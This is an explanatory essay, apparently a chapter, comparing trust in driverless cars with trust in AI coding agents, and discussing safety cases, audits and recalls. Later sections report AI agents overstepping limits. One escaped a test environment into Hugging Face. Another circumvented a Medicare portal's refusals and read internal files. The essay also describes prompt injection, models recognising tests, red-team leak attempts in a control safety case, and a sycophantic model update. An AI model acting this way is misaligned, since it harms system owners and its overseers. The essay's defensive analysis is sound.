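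YouGov's two polls, one taken before the school-bus recall and the Santa Monica crash and one after, found a small rise in enthusiasm for driverless cars. The incidents evidently didn't cause a collapse in enthusiasm, but they may have held back a larger increase, since other things also changed over those eight months, including the number of cities with robotaxis.

Trust in Level 2 systems rose between 2019 and 2025, according to the AAA Foundation's surveys, even though the BlueCruise crashes and Tesla's recall happened in those years. One possible reason is that people who read about such a crash blame the driver, who in Philadelphia was drunk and speeding. But a sober driver can also look at a navigation screen, as the driver in San Antonio did, and may have a car that is no better at detecting a stopped vehicle than the cars that crashed.

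### Is caution about Waymo undertrust?

A person who refuses a short Waymo ride through the city because of these incidents is probably too cautious. Waymo's crash record on city streets covers the months in which its cars were passing school buses, so it would include any injuries from those mistakes, and it still shows far fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had. News coverage can easily give the opposite impression. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reports that crashes involving Waymos in Los Angeles tripled in 2025 as the company added cars, while the rate per mile was falling.

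The evidence supports caution on freeways. Waymo's comparison with human drivers excludes them, and a record from city streets is weak evidence about roads where cars travel two or three times as fast and roadworks close whole lanes. A car has nearly five times as much kinetic energy at 65 mph as at 30 mph. Remote assistance is also less useful on freeways. At 70 mph a car covers 31 metres per second, and Andrew Hawkins of The Verge said in KJZZ's *Waymo pulled its driverless cars from all U.S. freeways. Here's why* (2026) that the delay in reaching a remote operator becomes a big problem at that speed.

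The DMV left Waymo's city service running and restricted the cars only on the roads where they had repeatedly failed, which is close to calibrated trust. Waymo could object that its cars had no collisions in the closed lanes, and that banning them moves passengers to human drivers, who also crash on freeways. That objection would be strong if Waymo had shown that its cars were safer than human drivers on freeways, but it hasn't yet, and the people working in the closed lanes never agreed to be part of a test.

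School buses are a harder case because they stop on the same city streets where Waymo has a good record. But injuries at school buses are too rare to judge from that record whether the cars handle the buses well, and one mistake could kill a child. So Austin's request that Waymo stay off the roads at school times was reasonable. Passengers would have lost some rides, but most of the service could have continued.

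Waymo's assurances that it has fixed a fault deserve less trust than its crash record. It said in December 2025 that its cars handled school buses better than people do, and more violations followed. It put its cars back on the freeways in June 2026, and they were driving in closed lanes again by October. Insurers and outside researchers have examined the crash record, but the public had only the company's word that the fixes worked until the cars failed again. Regulators could ask for more evidence before ending a restriction, such as a test Waymo hasn't seen in advance that includes closed lanes and hidden police officers.

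## How people trust and supervise AI assistants

Suppose the commuter is a programmer. At work she uses an AI assistant, a program such as ChatGPT or Claude that answers questions and writes text or code on request. She also uses an agent, an AI system that uses tools to edit files, run programs or send messages, and keeps working until it finishes or needs her input. She asks the agent to change how an online shop calculates sales tax. Twenty minutes later it reports that it has edited twelve files and that all the tests pass. She has to decide how carefully to read the changes.

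Like a Level 2 driver or one of Bainbridge's plant operators, she has little reason to look closely after a long run without errors. She may also get no warning of an error, because if the agent has rounded the tax in the wrong place, the program still runs and the agent's report looks the same as it would for a correct change.

A driver may have two seconds to react, while a programmer can usually test code before anyone uses it and undo it afterwards. She is still short of time, because reading twelve files may take an hour and her employer may expect her to finish several such tasks a day. Her mistakes can also stay hidden for longer. A driver soon notices that the car has left its lane, but a shop's software could charge the wrong tax for months.

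### What users of Claude Code approve and interrupt

A programmer can approve each of an agent's actions in advance, or let the agent run and interrupt it when something looks wrong. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines how people make this choice in Claude Code, its coding agent. Anthropic sells the product it studied, and it used its own model, Claude, to classify much of the data, which outsiders can't check.

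Claude Code asks for approval before each action unless the user changes the settings. People with fewer than 50 sessions let it run with full automatic approval in about 20% of their sessions. Among people with 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn lasts from the moment the agent starts working until it stops.)

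Anthropic concludes that experienced users have changed how they supervise rather than stopped supervising. That is plausible, since someone who approves every step rarely needs to interrupt. The conclusion is also more encouraging than the research on drivers, who look away more when assistance is on. But the interruption rate doesn't show how many errors users caught. Only 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical context or corrections. Users also interrupted for other reasons, such as the agent being slow or having already helped enough. To find out whether people interrupt when they should, Anthropic would also need to count the errors that nobody stopped.

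Experienced users may also have been different from the start. The figures cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published them five months later, so anyone with 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have been unusually willing to approve everything automatically from their first week, while people who distrusted the agent probably used it less or stopped. Comparing the same people's early and late sessions would show how much they changed.

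Anthropic also looked at agents its customers built with its models. People were involved in 87% of the actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones. Complex tasks need more supervision if agents make more mistakes on them, although approving every step becomes impractical when there are hundreds. Claude Code partly compensates by stopping to ask questions more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Like a Level 3 car's request to intervene, this helps only when the system detects that it has a problem, and Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may not stop at the right moments.

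### Could the models have worked with less supervision?

Anthropic also claims that models can handle more autonomy than people give them, which it calls a "deployment overhang". This amounts to saying that users trust the models too little.

How long Claude Code works before stopping is one piece of evidence about trust. The longest turns (the 99.9th percentile) grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. They grew smoothly instead of jumping whenever a new model came out, so Anthropic infers that the existing models could already have worked for longer. But users may also take weeks to try a new model on bigger tasks, which would smooth out any jump. The median turn lasted only about 45 seconds, which is also weak evidence about trust because small tasks finish quickly.

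A second piece of evidence comes from Anthropic's own use of Claude Code. From August to December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on the staff's hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. The models improved during those months, so the staff may have intervened less because they had less to correct, in which case their reliance increased in line with the models' capability.

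Anthropic's third comparison uses a measurement by METR, a research organisation that tests what AI models can do. METR gives models tasks, mostly in software, and estimates how long each would take a skilled person. In November 2025, it estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% chance of completing tasks that would take a person 4 hours 49 minutes, a length METR calls the model's 50% "time horizon". The 95% interval ran from just under 2 hours to about 20 hours. Anthropic compared this with the longest turns, which lasted 42 minutes, but warned that the two figures aren't directly comparable because METR's measures how long a person would need, not how long the model runs.

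The larger problem is the 50%. For an 80% chance of success, Opus 4.5's horizon was only 27 minutes. METR fits a curve in which success becomes less likely as tasks get longer:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/289)^k)

Here t is the task's length in minutes, 289 minutes is the 50% horizon, and the 80% horizon implies that k is about 0.58. The curve gives a success rate of about 71% on one-hour tasks and reaches 95% only for tasks of about two minutes, although a test of only such short tasks might give a different result.

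A model that fails half the time can still be useful if the user checks its work. Suppose a task takes the programmer H minutes by hand, checking the agent's attempt takes c minutes and always reveals a failure, and after a failure she does the task herself. On average she then spends

c + (1 − p)H

minutes, which is less than H whenever c is less than pH. For a task of 4 hours 49 minutes with p = 0.5, using the agent saves time if she can check the result in less than about 2 hours 24 minutes. If she accepted the result without checking, she would have a failed task half the time. A programmer who uses such a model but refuses to trust it unchecked is not lagging behind its capability.

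The 50% success rate is an average over many tasks, and a model may nearly always succeed at some five-hour tasks and nearly always fail at others. An experienced user who has learned which long tasks the model does reliably could reasonably give it those. That knowledge is a better reason to give the model more autonomy than its average horizon is, but a new user doesn't have it.

These figures for Opus 4.5 are now out of date and serve only as an illustration. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) used a revised set of tasks, on which the same model's 50% horizon was 320 minutes. In March, METR corrected an error that had inflated recent models' results by up to 20%. By May, it estimated that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours, and warned that its tasks couldn't reliably measure anything longer. The best models can therefore do much longer tasks than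 Opus 4.5 could, but METR can no longer say precisely how long. Any model, however long its 50% horizon, still fails half the tasks of that length.

### When people can't read all the code

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed code change, which a colleague normally reviews before it becomes part of the product.

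The developers roughly doubled their output by the tenth month, when about 90% of pull requests carried the company's label for AI-written changes. The total number of pull requests had tripled, but the number of reviewers had grown by only half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The kind of review changed too:

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
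| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with written comments | about 39% | about 21% |
| An automated review by AI | about 19% | about 84% |

These figures don't necessarily mean that reviewers had come to trust the AI too much. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, and handled the extra work mostly by approving more changes without comment. Some may have distrusted the code but had no time to read it. Reviewers also weren't more lenient towards AI-written code than towards other code. When He and colleagues compared changes of similar size by the same author in the same month, the AI-written ones were no less likely to get a human review. They received about 9% more comments, and the time from first human review to merging was about 20% longer.

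The researchers found no sudden drop in quality. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. These measures miss defects nobody has noticed yet, such as a wrong tax rate on an unusual product.

There is another reason why a stable rate of reversals isn't very reassuring. Suppose a review with comments catches 60% of the defects in a change, and other changes get no useful check. The fall in commented reviews from 39% to 21% would then raise the share of defects that get through by only ten percentage points, from 77% to 87%, because most changes never received comments. Automated reviewers could cancel that increase by catching one in eight of the remaining defects. But with three times as many changes, and the same number of defects in each, roughly three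 times as many defects would still reach customers.

The company gave its developers unlimited use of commercial AI tools, so He and colleagues treat its gain in output as an upper bound, not a typical result. But other companies may be moving in the same direction. Uber attributed more than 70% of its pull requests to agents in August 2026, according to Libnanews' *Developers*, though Uber still requires human approval at some points.

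### What people say about their trust

Surveys found that programmers' use of AI tools rose up to 2025 while their trust in them fell. In the large annual survey run by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, 62% of respondents used AI tools in 2024 and 79% in 2025, according to the site's *A look back before we look forward* (2026). Meanwhile, ADTmag's *Stack Overflow Survey* (2026) reported that trust in the accuracy of AI fell from 40% to 29%, and that 46% of respondents actively distrusted it.

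Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026) then announced a huge rise in trust, from 31% to more than 87%. Most of that rise may come from a change in the question. In 2025 people chose between degrees of trust and distrust in the accuracy of AI, but in 2026 they chose between these answers:

| Answer in 2026 | Share |
|---|---|
| I trust it when I can easily verify the output | 48.0% |
| I trust it for many tasks, but not important work decisions | 16.3% |
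| I trust it for low-risk work tasks only | 16.3% |
| I do not trust it for most work tasks | 12.3% |
| I trust it for many tasks, including important work decisions | 6.6% |

Someone who chose "somewhat distrust" in 2025 could have picked the first answer in 2026 without changing her mind. That answer hardly describes trust as Lee and See define it, because a person who verifies the output faces little uncertainty or vulnerability. The total without that answer is 39%.

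The respondents' habits are fairly consistent with their caution. According to Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), 67% of people who develop software with AI use it to write code in areas they know, where they can judge the result, but only 20% use it to deploy, operate or troubleshoot systems that customers depend on. The respondents were volunteers, many recruited through Stack Overflow's site, so these percentages may not hold for all programmers.

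A survey by Sonar, which sells code-checking software, found less careful habits. @IT's *AIコーディングが日常化、だが「コードを信頼できない」「検証もやり切れない」* (2026) reports that 96% of more than 1,100 developers didn't fully trust AI-written code to work correctly, but only 48% always checked it before adding it to a project. So at least 48% doubted the code but didn't always check it. Skipping checks is sensible for a prototype that nobody depends on, but 58% of the developers also used AI on critical services. Sonar's question doesn't show whether these were the developers who skipped checks. Most human-written code would also fail the standard of being "fully" trusted.

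Experience also affects how programmers compare AI with themselves. In a survey of 28,945 developers by the software company JetBrains, 60% of those with one or two years' experience thought AI's solutions were better than their own, compared with 47% of those with at least 16 years, according to IT之家's *全球近 3 万开发者洞察* (2026). The beginners may well be right, since they have more to gain from help, but they are also less able to recognise when the AI is wrong.

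The best international survey of the general public dates from around the start of 2025, when Nicole Gillespie and colleagues at the University of Melbourne, working with the consultancy KPMG, questioned more than 48,000 people in 47 countries. They found that 66% used AI regularly but only 46% were willing to trust it. Among people who used AI at work, 66% said they had relied on its output without evaluating it. So, as with programmers, low stated trust doesn't guarantee that people check the output.

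### Experiments on overreliance and misjudged gains

Surveys can't show whether people rely on AI when it is wrong, because respondents often don't know when it was wrong. Sunnie Kim and colleagues (2025) tested this in an experiment by giving 308 people answers from a language model, some of which the researchers knew were wrong. Adding an explanation made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, much as it did for Dzindolet's participants with the aid for spotting soldiers. People relied less on wrong answers when the model also gave sources, or when its explanation contradicted itself. This supports the view of the 93% of Stack Overflow's respondents who consider it at least somewhat important that AI cites its sources.

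Reducing overreliance doesn't necessarily improve calibration. Jessica Bo, Sophia Wan and Ashton Anderson (2025) tested warnings and similar measures on 400 people solving logic and estimation problems with a language model's advice. The measures made people follow wrong advice less often, but generally didn't make them better at telling wrong advice from right.

People also misjudge how much AI has helped them. Daniela Fernandes and colleagues (2026) had 246 people use ChatGPT to solve 20 logic problems from the American law school admission test. The participants scored about 3 points higher than people usually do without it, but on average they overestimated their scores by about 4 points. Those who knew more about AI judged themselves less accurately.

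In a 2025 study, METR found that experienced programmers misjudged whether AI saved them time. It recruited 16 programmers for 246 tasks in software projects they had worked on for years, and decided at random whether they could use AI for each task. They expected AI to save them 24% of their time and afterwards thought it had saved 20%, but the tasks took 19% longer with AI. The programmers could check the code well, but they had no easy way to tell how long the same task would have taken without AI.

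The finding of a slowdown is out of date because the programmers used models from early 2025, and it came from projects they already knew extremely well. METR reported in February 2026 that a follow-up pointed towards a speed-up, but that the effect had become difficult to measure because many developers didn't want to do certain tasks without AI. Libnanews describes earlier trials with 4,867 developers at three companies, in which those who used GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, completed 26% more tasks a week. The finding about self-assessment may last longer than the one about speed, because better models don't make it easier to guess how long a task would have taken by hand.

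Supervising an agent also takes skills that people may not acquire if the agent does the work. Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin of Anthropic (2026) had 52 programmers, most of them fairly junior, learn an unfamiliar programming library. Those with an AI assistant finished only slightly faster, a difference that chance could explain. They scored 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for those without one. The single short session doesn't show what happens over a career, but a company that wants people to review AI-written code in ten years has to give its beginners some practice at writing code themselves.

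### Which users trust too much or too little

Experienced programmers who use AI on code they know, with tests that quickly reveal mistakes, seem to trust it roughly the right amount. They use it heavily, and about half say their trust depends on being able to check its work. They do misjudge how much time it saves them, which could lead a manager to set unrealistic targets but doesn't by itself let bad code through.

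There is only weak evidence that people trust AI assistants too little. The most likely cases involve small changes that are easy to undo, which people still often approve one by one. If an agent gets 999 of 1,000 such changes right, approving each one wastes time and probably teaches the user to click without reading. But Anthropic hasn't published an error rate for these changes, so nobody outside the company can tell how much supervision is unnecessary. For long tasks, the 80% horizon of Opus 4.5 was a good reason to keep checking.

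Overtrust is clearest among people who can't easily judge an answer, such as the participants who followed wrong advice on logic problems. Beginners who use AI for unfamiliar work are in a similar position. The company that He and colleagues studied may be relying too much on unreviewed code. Confirming that would require searching a random sample of the unreviewed changes for defects and comparing them with the reviewed ones.

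For some questions, nobody can say how much trust would be right. Benk and Sokol imagine a hiker who asks an AI tool which of two paths to take as a storm approaches. It correctly recommends the shorter one, which has no trees for shelter, and she slips on the wet ground and hurts her head. The tool was right about the distance, but it isn't clear that the distance was what she needed to know. Similarly, someone who asks an assistant whether to change careers can check what it tells her about salaries, but there is no list of correct answers to measure her trust in its advice against.

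## Which vehicle safety methods carry over to AI assistants

A sales tax calculation has a right answer, unlike a career decision, so the programmer can trust her agent too much or too little. She needs evidence to tell which. Vehicle regulators have spent years working out what evidence to ask for, and AI researchers and companies have begun to borrow their methods.

### Levels of automation

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, propose five levels, each named after the user's role. Here is how they might apply to the tax change:

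| Level | User's role | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | She plans and writes the change, and the agent helps when asked |
| 2 | Collaborator | They divide the work, and she can take over the agent's part at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans and does the work, and asks her how to round the tax |
| 4 | Approver | The agent contacts her only if it is stuck or needs permission, for example to put the code live |
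| 5 | Observer | The agent does everything, and she can only read its logs or switch it off |

Like SAE's levels, these levels describe a system's design, not how well it works. A developer can make a very capable agent ask before every step, or let a weak one work alone on simple tasks. Feng and colleagues suggest that an outside body issue "autonomy certificates" stating the highest level at which an agent may operate with given tools in a given environment. If the developer added a tool that could edit a database, the certificate would lapse until the developer renewed it. A similar rule for cars would help with overnight software updates.

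The two scales differ on responsibility. SAE's levels specify who has to watch the road, while Feng's specify when the agent involves the user but not what she has to check. A programmer who approves the release at level 4 may be vouching for all twelve files or only confirming that this is a good time to release. Feng and colleagues recognise that users may approve actions without thinking, but leave open how to prevent this. They also note that an agent that can take a risky action after one click of approval may be about as dangerous as one that needs no approval.

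The proposed test for assigning levels is less convincing. An evaluator runs the agent without help, then gradually adds help until the agent passes a set share of tasks. The amount of help needed determines the level. But this largely measures capability, which the proposal is meant to keep separate from autonomy. If the pass mark were 90%, an agent that failed one task in ten without help could still be rated level 5.

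Researchers haven't agreed on one scale either. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) compares several and shows that they can use the same word in opposite ways. On one scale the "consultant" is the AI, at level 2, while on Feng's it is the user, at level 3. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) uses another scale, from agents that only observe to agents that delegate work to other agents. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) adopts Feng's levels and cites SAE's as proof that regulation can be based on such a scale. But that required a shared scale, which AI agents don't have today, so a customer who hears that an agent is "level 3" learns very little.

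### Operational design domain

The shop can give its agent something like an operational design domain by limiting its tasks, data and permissions. It might let the agent edit the tax files and run the tests, but not access customer records or the live shop. These limits are most reliable when separate software enforces them, because an agent can misread a written instruction or find a way around it.

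Permissions limit what an agent can access or change, but unlike a car's domain, they don't describe the conditions in which it should perform well. An agent with permission to edit the tax files may still get the rule for second-hand goods wrong. A car can detect heavy rain or the end of its map, but an agent has no comparable way to detect that it has misunderstood a tax rule.

A general assistant is much harder to bound than a coding agent. One person might ask for help with a drug dose, a tenancy agreement and a birthday poem in the same afternoon. A company can narrow the scope by building a product that only handles refunds of up to £50, which testers could cover fairly well, but people value a general assistant mostly because it has no such limits. Even vehicle engineers struggle to describe a domain completely. Koopman (2025) points out in *What's Missing From Computer-Based System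 Safety?* that real operating environments change and can't be fully defined.

A driverless car that leaves its domain has to reach a minimal risk condition, and agents need an equivalent. Stopping can be dangerous. On *Just Turn Off All the Computers*, an episode of the podcast Embedded, Philip Koopman recalled rental scooters that braked suddenly and threw their riders. He guessed that the software might lock the brake when the rider appears not to have paid, without checking whether the scooter is moving. An agent that runs out of budget after converting half of a shop's prices to another currency could also do damage by stopping. In many such cases, a good solution is to group changes, as database engineers do, so that either all of them take effect or none do.

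### Miles and the human benchmark

Suppose the shop wants to show, with 95% confidence, that its agent takes a harmful action in fewer than 1 in 10,000 tasks. By the same calculation as for a fleet without a fatal crash, the agent would have to complete about 3 × 10,000 = 30,000 tasks without a harmful action. A single harmful action would raise the requirement to about 47,000 tasks. A popular agent could complete that many in a day, whereas Waymo needed years to reach 100 million miles. The conditions attached to the number are harder to meet:

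- The tasks must be of the same kind. If 29,000 of them were summaries of documents and 1,000 involved deleting files, the result would show only that harmful deletions happen in fewer than about 3 in 1,000 deletion tasks.
- The model version must stay the same throughout, as must the agent's tools and instructions. In principle the count starts again after every update.
- Someone must notice every harmful action. If reviewers catch only half of them, 30,000 apparently faultless tasks support a limit of 1 in 5,000.

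The result could also sound more reassuring than it is, because an agent that does a million tasks a day could take almost 100 harmful actions daily and still meet the target.

AI assistants have no agreed unit of exposure to replace the mile. Suppose two agents each take one harmful action per 1,000 tasks, but one needs 10 steps per task and the other needs 200. Measured per step, the second agent looks twenty times as safe, although a customer who gives either one a task runs the same risk.

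There is usually no human benchmark either. Researchers can compare Waymo with human drivers because police and insurers record crashes and governments estimate mileage. Nobody keeps comparable records of how often programmers misapply a tax rule or office workers send a file to the wrong person. For a narrow job such as handling refunds, a company could create its own benchmark by giving, say, 5,000 old requests to both its staff and the agent, then having assessors grade the decisions without knowing who made them. The results would be good evidence about how the agent handles refunds, but not about its other work.

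An agent could also beat the human average and still be unacceptable. Koopman (2024) called beating the human average only a starting point for driverless cars. An assistant could give better medical advice than a website on average, but worse advice to people who describe their symptoms in poor English. In *Robotaxi Scaling Is Just Beginning*, Koopman adds that fewer crashes don't make up for blocked fire engines and honking at night. Agents might cause a similar problem by submitting large amounts of mediocre code that volunteers on a software project have to read and reject.

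### Safety cases

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers of the most advanced models use safety cases to explain why a system is safe enough to develop or deploy. The proposal doesn't cover companies that build products on these models, such as a shop that connects an agent to its payment system. This gap is considerable because a safety case applies only to a given context, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), and the developer of a general model knows few of the contexts in which people will use it.

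The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has helped to work out what such an argument could look like. *A sketch of an AI control safety case* (2025), by Tomek Korbak, Joshua Clymer and colleagues, some of them from the institute, describes a hypothetical agent that works inside an AI company and might try to leak confidential data. The argument doesn't assume that the agent is well-behaved. A red team, playing the attacker, builds models that try to leak data in a replica of the company's systems, and the developer measures how often its safeguards stop them. The argument depends on three claims: that the red team's models tried as hard as they could, that the safeguards work as well in real use as in the replica, and that the developer extrapolated cautiously. A critic can challenge each claim separately, just as they could challenge the braking distances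 in the toy safety case for the van.

Developers of the leading agents can no longer rely on the simpler argument that their models aren't capable of serious harm through hacking. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.

Two months later, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (2026) stated that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. (Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for good results.) OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it is difficult to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because models become more complex in unexpected ways as they become more capable. According to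 The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* (2026), the guidelines recommend tamper-proof records of what agents do and monitoring that can pause a run automatically. The guidelines don't cover how a model is used after training.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) goes further, saying that the company has introduced safety cases and now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and again before release. It also says that OpenAI has held back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, to allow more time to meet its safety standards. The reviewers it names are an internal advisory group and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so a programmer who relies on their judgement is relying on the company that sells her the agent, even if the reviewers are excellent. Under UN Regulation 185, by contrast, a government authority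 reviews the safety case.

Koopman, who helped create the UL 4600 standard, thinks AI developers can learn a lot from safety engineers. Anthony James (2026) reports in *Testing alone is not enough to improve embodied AI safety* that, at a conference in June 2026, Koopman called the idea that testing makes a product safe a "big misunderstanding" and said many people in AI don't understand safety assurance. On the podcast, he said that bug-free code can still be dangerous if the people who wrote the requirements overlooked a hazard. He was talking about robotaxis, medical devices and other physical products, but the argument applies equally well to an agent that can change a company's files.

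Koopman (2025), in *Quick Look At Redefining Safety*, also asks who prevents misuse of an autonomous system, and who responds when it leaves the environment it was meant for. In a Level 2 car, the driver is supposed to do both. When an AI agent works alone for hours, nobody does either job unless a person or other software has been assigned to it.

### The Medicare portal

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent got into non-public files on a website of Medicare, Australia's public health insurer. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened from documents released in parliament. The agent, an internal version without the usual safeguards of public models, was researching medical spending. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from a health institute, then turned to a portal that publishes Medicare statistics. The portal refused some of its requests,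 according to the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, and the agent got round the refusals. It ran commands on the server, read parts of internal files and created a small test file.

OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records, and Australia's deputy prime minister called the impact "relatively minor", as Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* (2026) reported. The government was angrier about how long it took to find out:

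| Date in 2026 (Australian time) | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent gets into the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal |
| 11 September | The agency's staff notice the email |
| 15 September | They confirm the vulnerability |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office is informed |
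| 24 September | The government tells the public |

OpenAI took 83 days to notify the agency. Up to 54 of those days passed before it recorded the incident, which it found while reviewing billions of old training and test runs. It notified the agency about four weeks later, and said it had needed that time for "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* (2026). The government hadn't noticed the breach either, and Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the government's investigation would also examine why.

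A car crash is much harder to miss than an incident like the one in the Medicare case. Even though Cruise failed to tell regulators about the dragging, a woman was injured, police responded and the car was stopped in the street. In the Medicare case, the only traces were in logs that nobody was checking for such incidents. A reporting deadline would have shortened only the last part of the delay, after someone found the incident, so developers also need a duty to look for incidents.

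The incident also shows a weakness in defining an agent's domain by the websites it may visit. The portal was a sensible place to look for medical statistics, so a list of permitted sites could well have included it, but the agent used it in the wrong way. OpenAI now considers it responsible to train its most advanced models without live internet access, which is much simpler to enforce. That limit can't apply to an agent whose customers want it to search the web.

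### Incident reports, audits and recalls

Current legal duties might not have covered the Medicare incident. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a governance framework that explains how its practices fit California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The California act requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. But the act's definition mostly concerns deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks, so an agent reading internal files on a foreign server probably falls outside it. Australia has no dedicated AI safety law yet, though the government hopes to introduce one in 2027.

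NHTSA's order for automated cars works better in this respect because it covers many minor crashes, so regulators can find a pattern in them before anyone dies. An equivalent order for AI agents could require a report whenever an agent gets into a system without authorisation, even if it does no damage. The company should also have to contact the affected organisation directly. With a 15-day limit counted from 12 August, Services Australia would have heard by 27 August, two weeks earlier than it did.

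Audits of a company's safety management may carry over better than any test of a model, because an auditor can examine how the company finds and handles problems even if nobody can list everything the model might do. In July, for instance, an auditor who knew nothing about the Medicare breach could have asked OpenAI who checked its agents' internet activity for break-ins and how soon after each run, and the answer would have been useful.

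So far, such audits depend largely on companies' cooperation. California's act requires developers to disclose the extent to which outside evaluators were involved, but it doesn't require an independent audit. The accord that six American technology companies signed at the White House in September 2026 provides for outside auditors, but it is voluntary. By contrast, carmakers seeking approval under the UN rules must undergo an audit.

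Recalling a model can be much faster than recalling a car. A company that runs its model on its own computers can switch every user to an older version at once, although it can't do this for copies that people have already downloaded. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update within days because the update had made the model excessively flattering. The EU's AI Act allows the European Commission to order the recall of a general-purpose model.

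But withdrawing a model doesn't undo its earlier work. If a version of the agent had spent a month writing code that rounded tax incorrectly, that code would stay in every shop that had accepted it. The developer would need to trace and warn those customers, as a carmaker traces the owners of cars with a bad part. Few customers are likely to have recorded which version wrote which line.

### Attackers, shared faults and models that recognise tests

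Car safety statistics mostly cover driving in which nobody is trying to cause a crash, though people do sometimes interfere with cars deliberately. Protesters in San Francisco, for example, disabled robotaxis by putting traffic cones on their bonnets. AI agents routinely face deliberate attacks because they read web pages, emails and files written by strangers. In a "prompt injection", an attacker hides an instruction in one of these texts, such as to send the user's passwords to a certain address, hoping the agent will obey it.

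An average failure rate is a poor guide to the risk from attackers. Suppose an agent obeys only 1 in 10,000 versions of a malicious instruction, and an attacker tries 30,000 versions on his own copy of the agent. By the same calculation the shop used to show its agent was safe, he has a 95% chance of finding at least one that works. He can then put that version on a popular website, where it may work on nearly everyone's agent. To resist him, the shop needs limits that hold even when the agent has been fooled, such as running it under an account that can't read passwords.

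The attack spreads easily because every customer has the same model. Cars in a fleet also share software, but a fleet has a few thousand cars, while a popular assistant has hundreds of millions of users, and many other companies build products on the same model. Shared faults also weaken automated review. An independent reviewer might miss one in ten of an agent's errors, but another copy of the model that misunderstood the tax rule may well approve the mistake every time. The advantage of identical copies is that evidence about one applies to all, which isn't true of human employees.

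A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. Volkswagen's diesel cars did this until regulators exposed it in 2015, because engineers had programmed them to detect emissions tests and run more cleanly during them. A language model can recognise a test without being programmed to. Joe Needham and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, asked models to distinguish records of tests from records of real use. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the best model scored 0.83 and a group of people scored 0.92.

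A model can recognise a test without behaving better in it, and the models in that study are now old. But if a model does behave better when it recognises a test, 30,000 faultless test tasks provide little evidence of what it will do for customers. OpenAI's guidelines recommend tracking how often models recognise tests and setting thresholds above which training can't continue. Evaluators can also make tests more realistic by copying real tasks, though the best evidence would come from monitoring real use, as it does for cars.

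### Previewing and undoing an agent's work

Agents are easier to make safe than cars in one important respect. An agent can often do its work on a copy and let the user inspect the result, whereas a car can't undo a turn. If the programmer accepts the tax change and later finds a mistake, she can restore the old files in seconds. A car that handled only 95% of junctions safely would be useless, but an agent that is right only 95% of the time may be acceptable for work that someone will check and can reverse.

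This also suggests that an agent should ask for approval only before steps that are hard to undo. If a task takes 200 steps and 5 of them are hard to undo, such as sending an email or making a payment, the user is more likely to read each request if the agent asks about those 5 than if it asks about all 200. Feng and colleagues caution that an agent may not reliably recognise which actions are consequential. The shop can instead have other software block all payments and outgoing emails until a person approves them.

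Some harm can't be undone, however. The Australian government can repair its portal, but OpenAI's agent has already read the files. Undoing a mistake also requires someone to notice it. If nobody notices for three months that the shop is charging the wrong tax, restoring the old code takes seconds, but refunding thousands of customers takes much longer.

The shop could catch most such errors by running the new tax code alongside the old code for a week. Both would calculate the tax on every real order, but the shop would charge customers only the amount from the old code, and the programmer would look at each order where the two differed. Carmakers do something similar when they run new driving software in the background while a person drives. But they can't observe how other road users would have reacted if the software had been driving, whereas the shop's orders would be the same whichever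 code calculated the tax.
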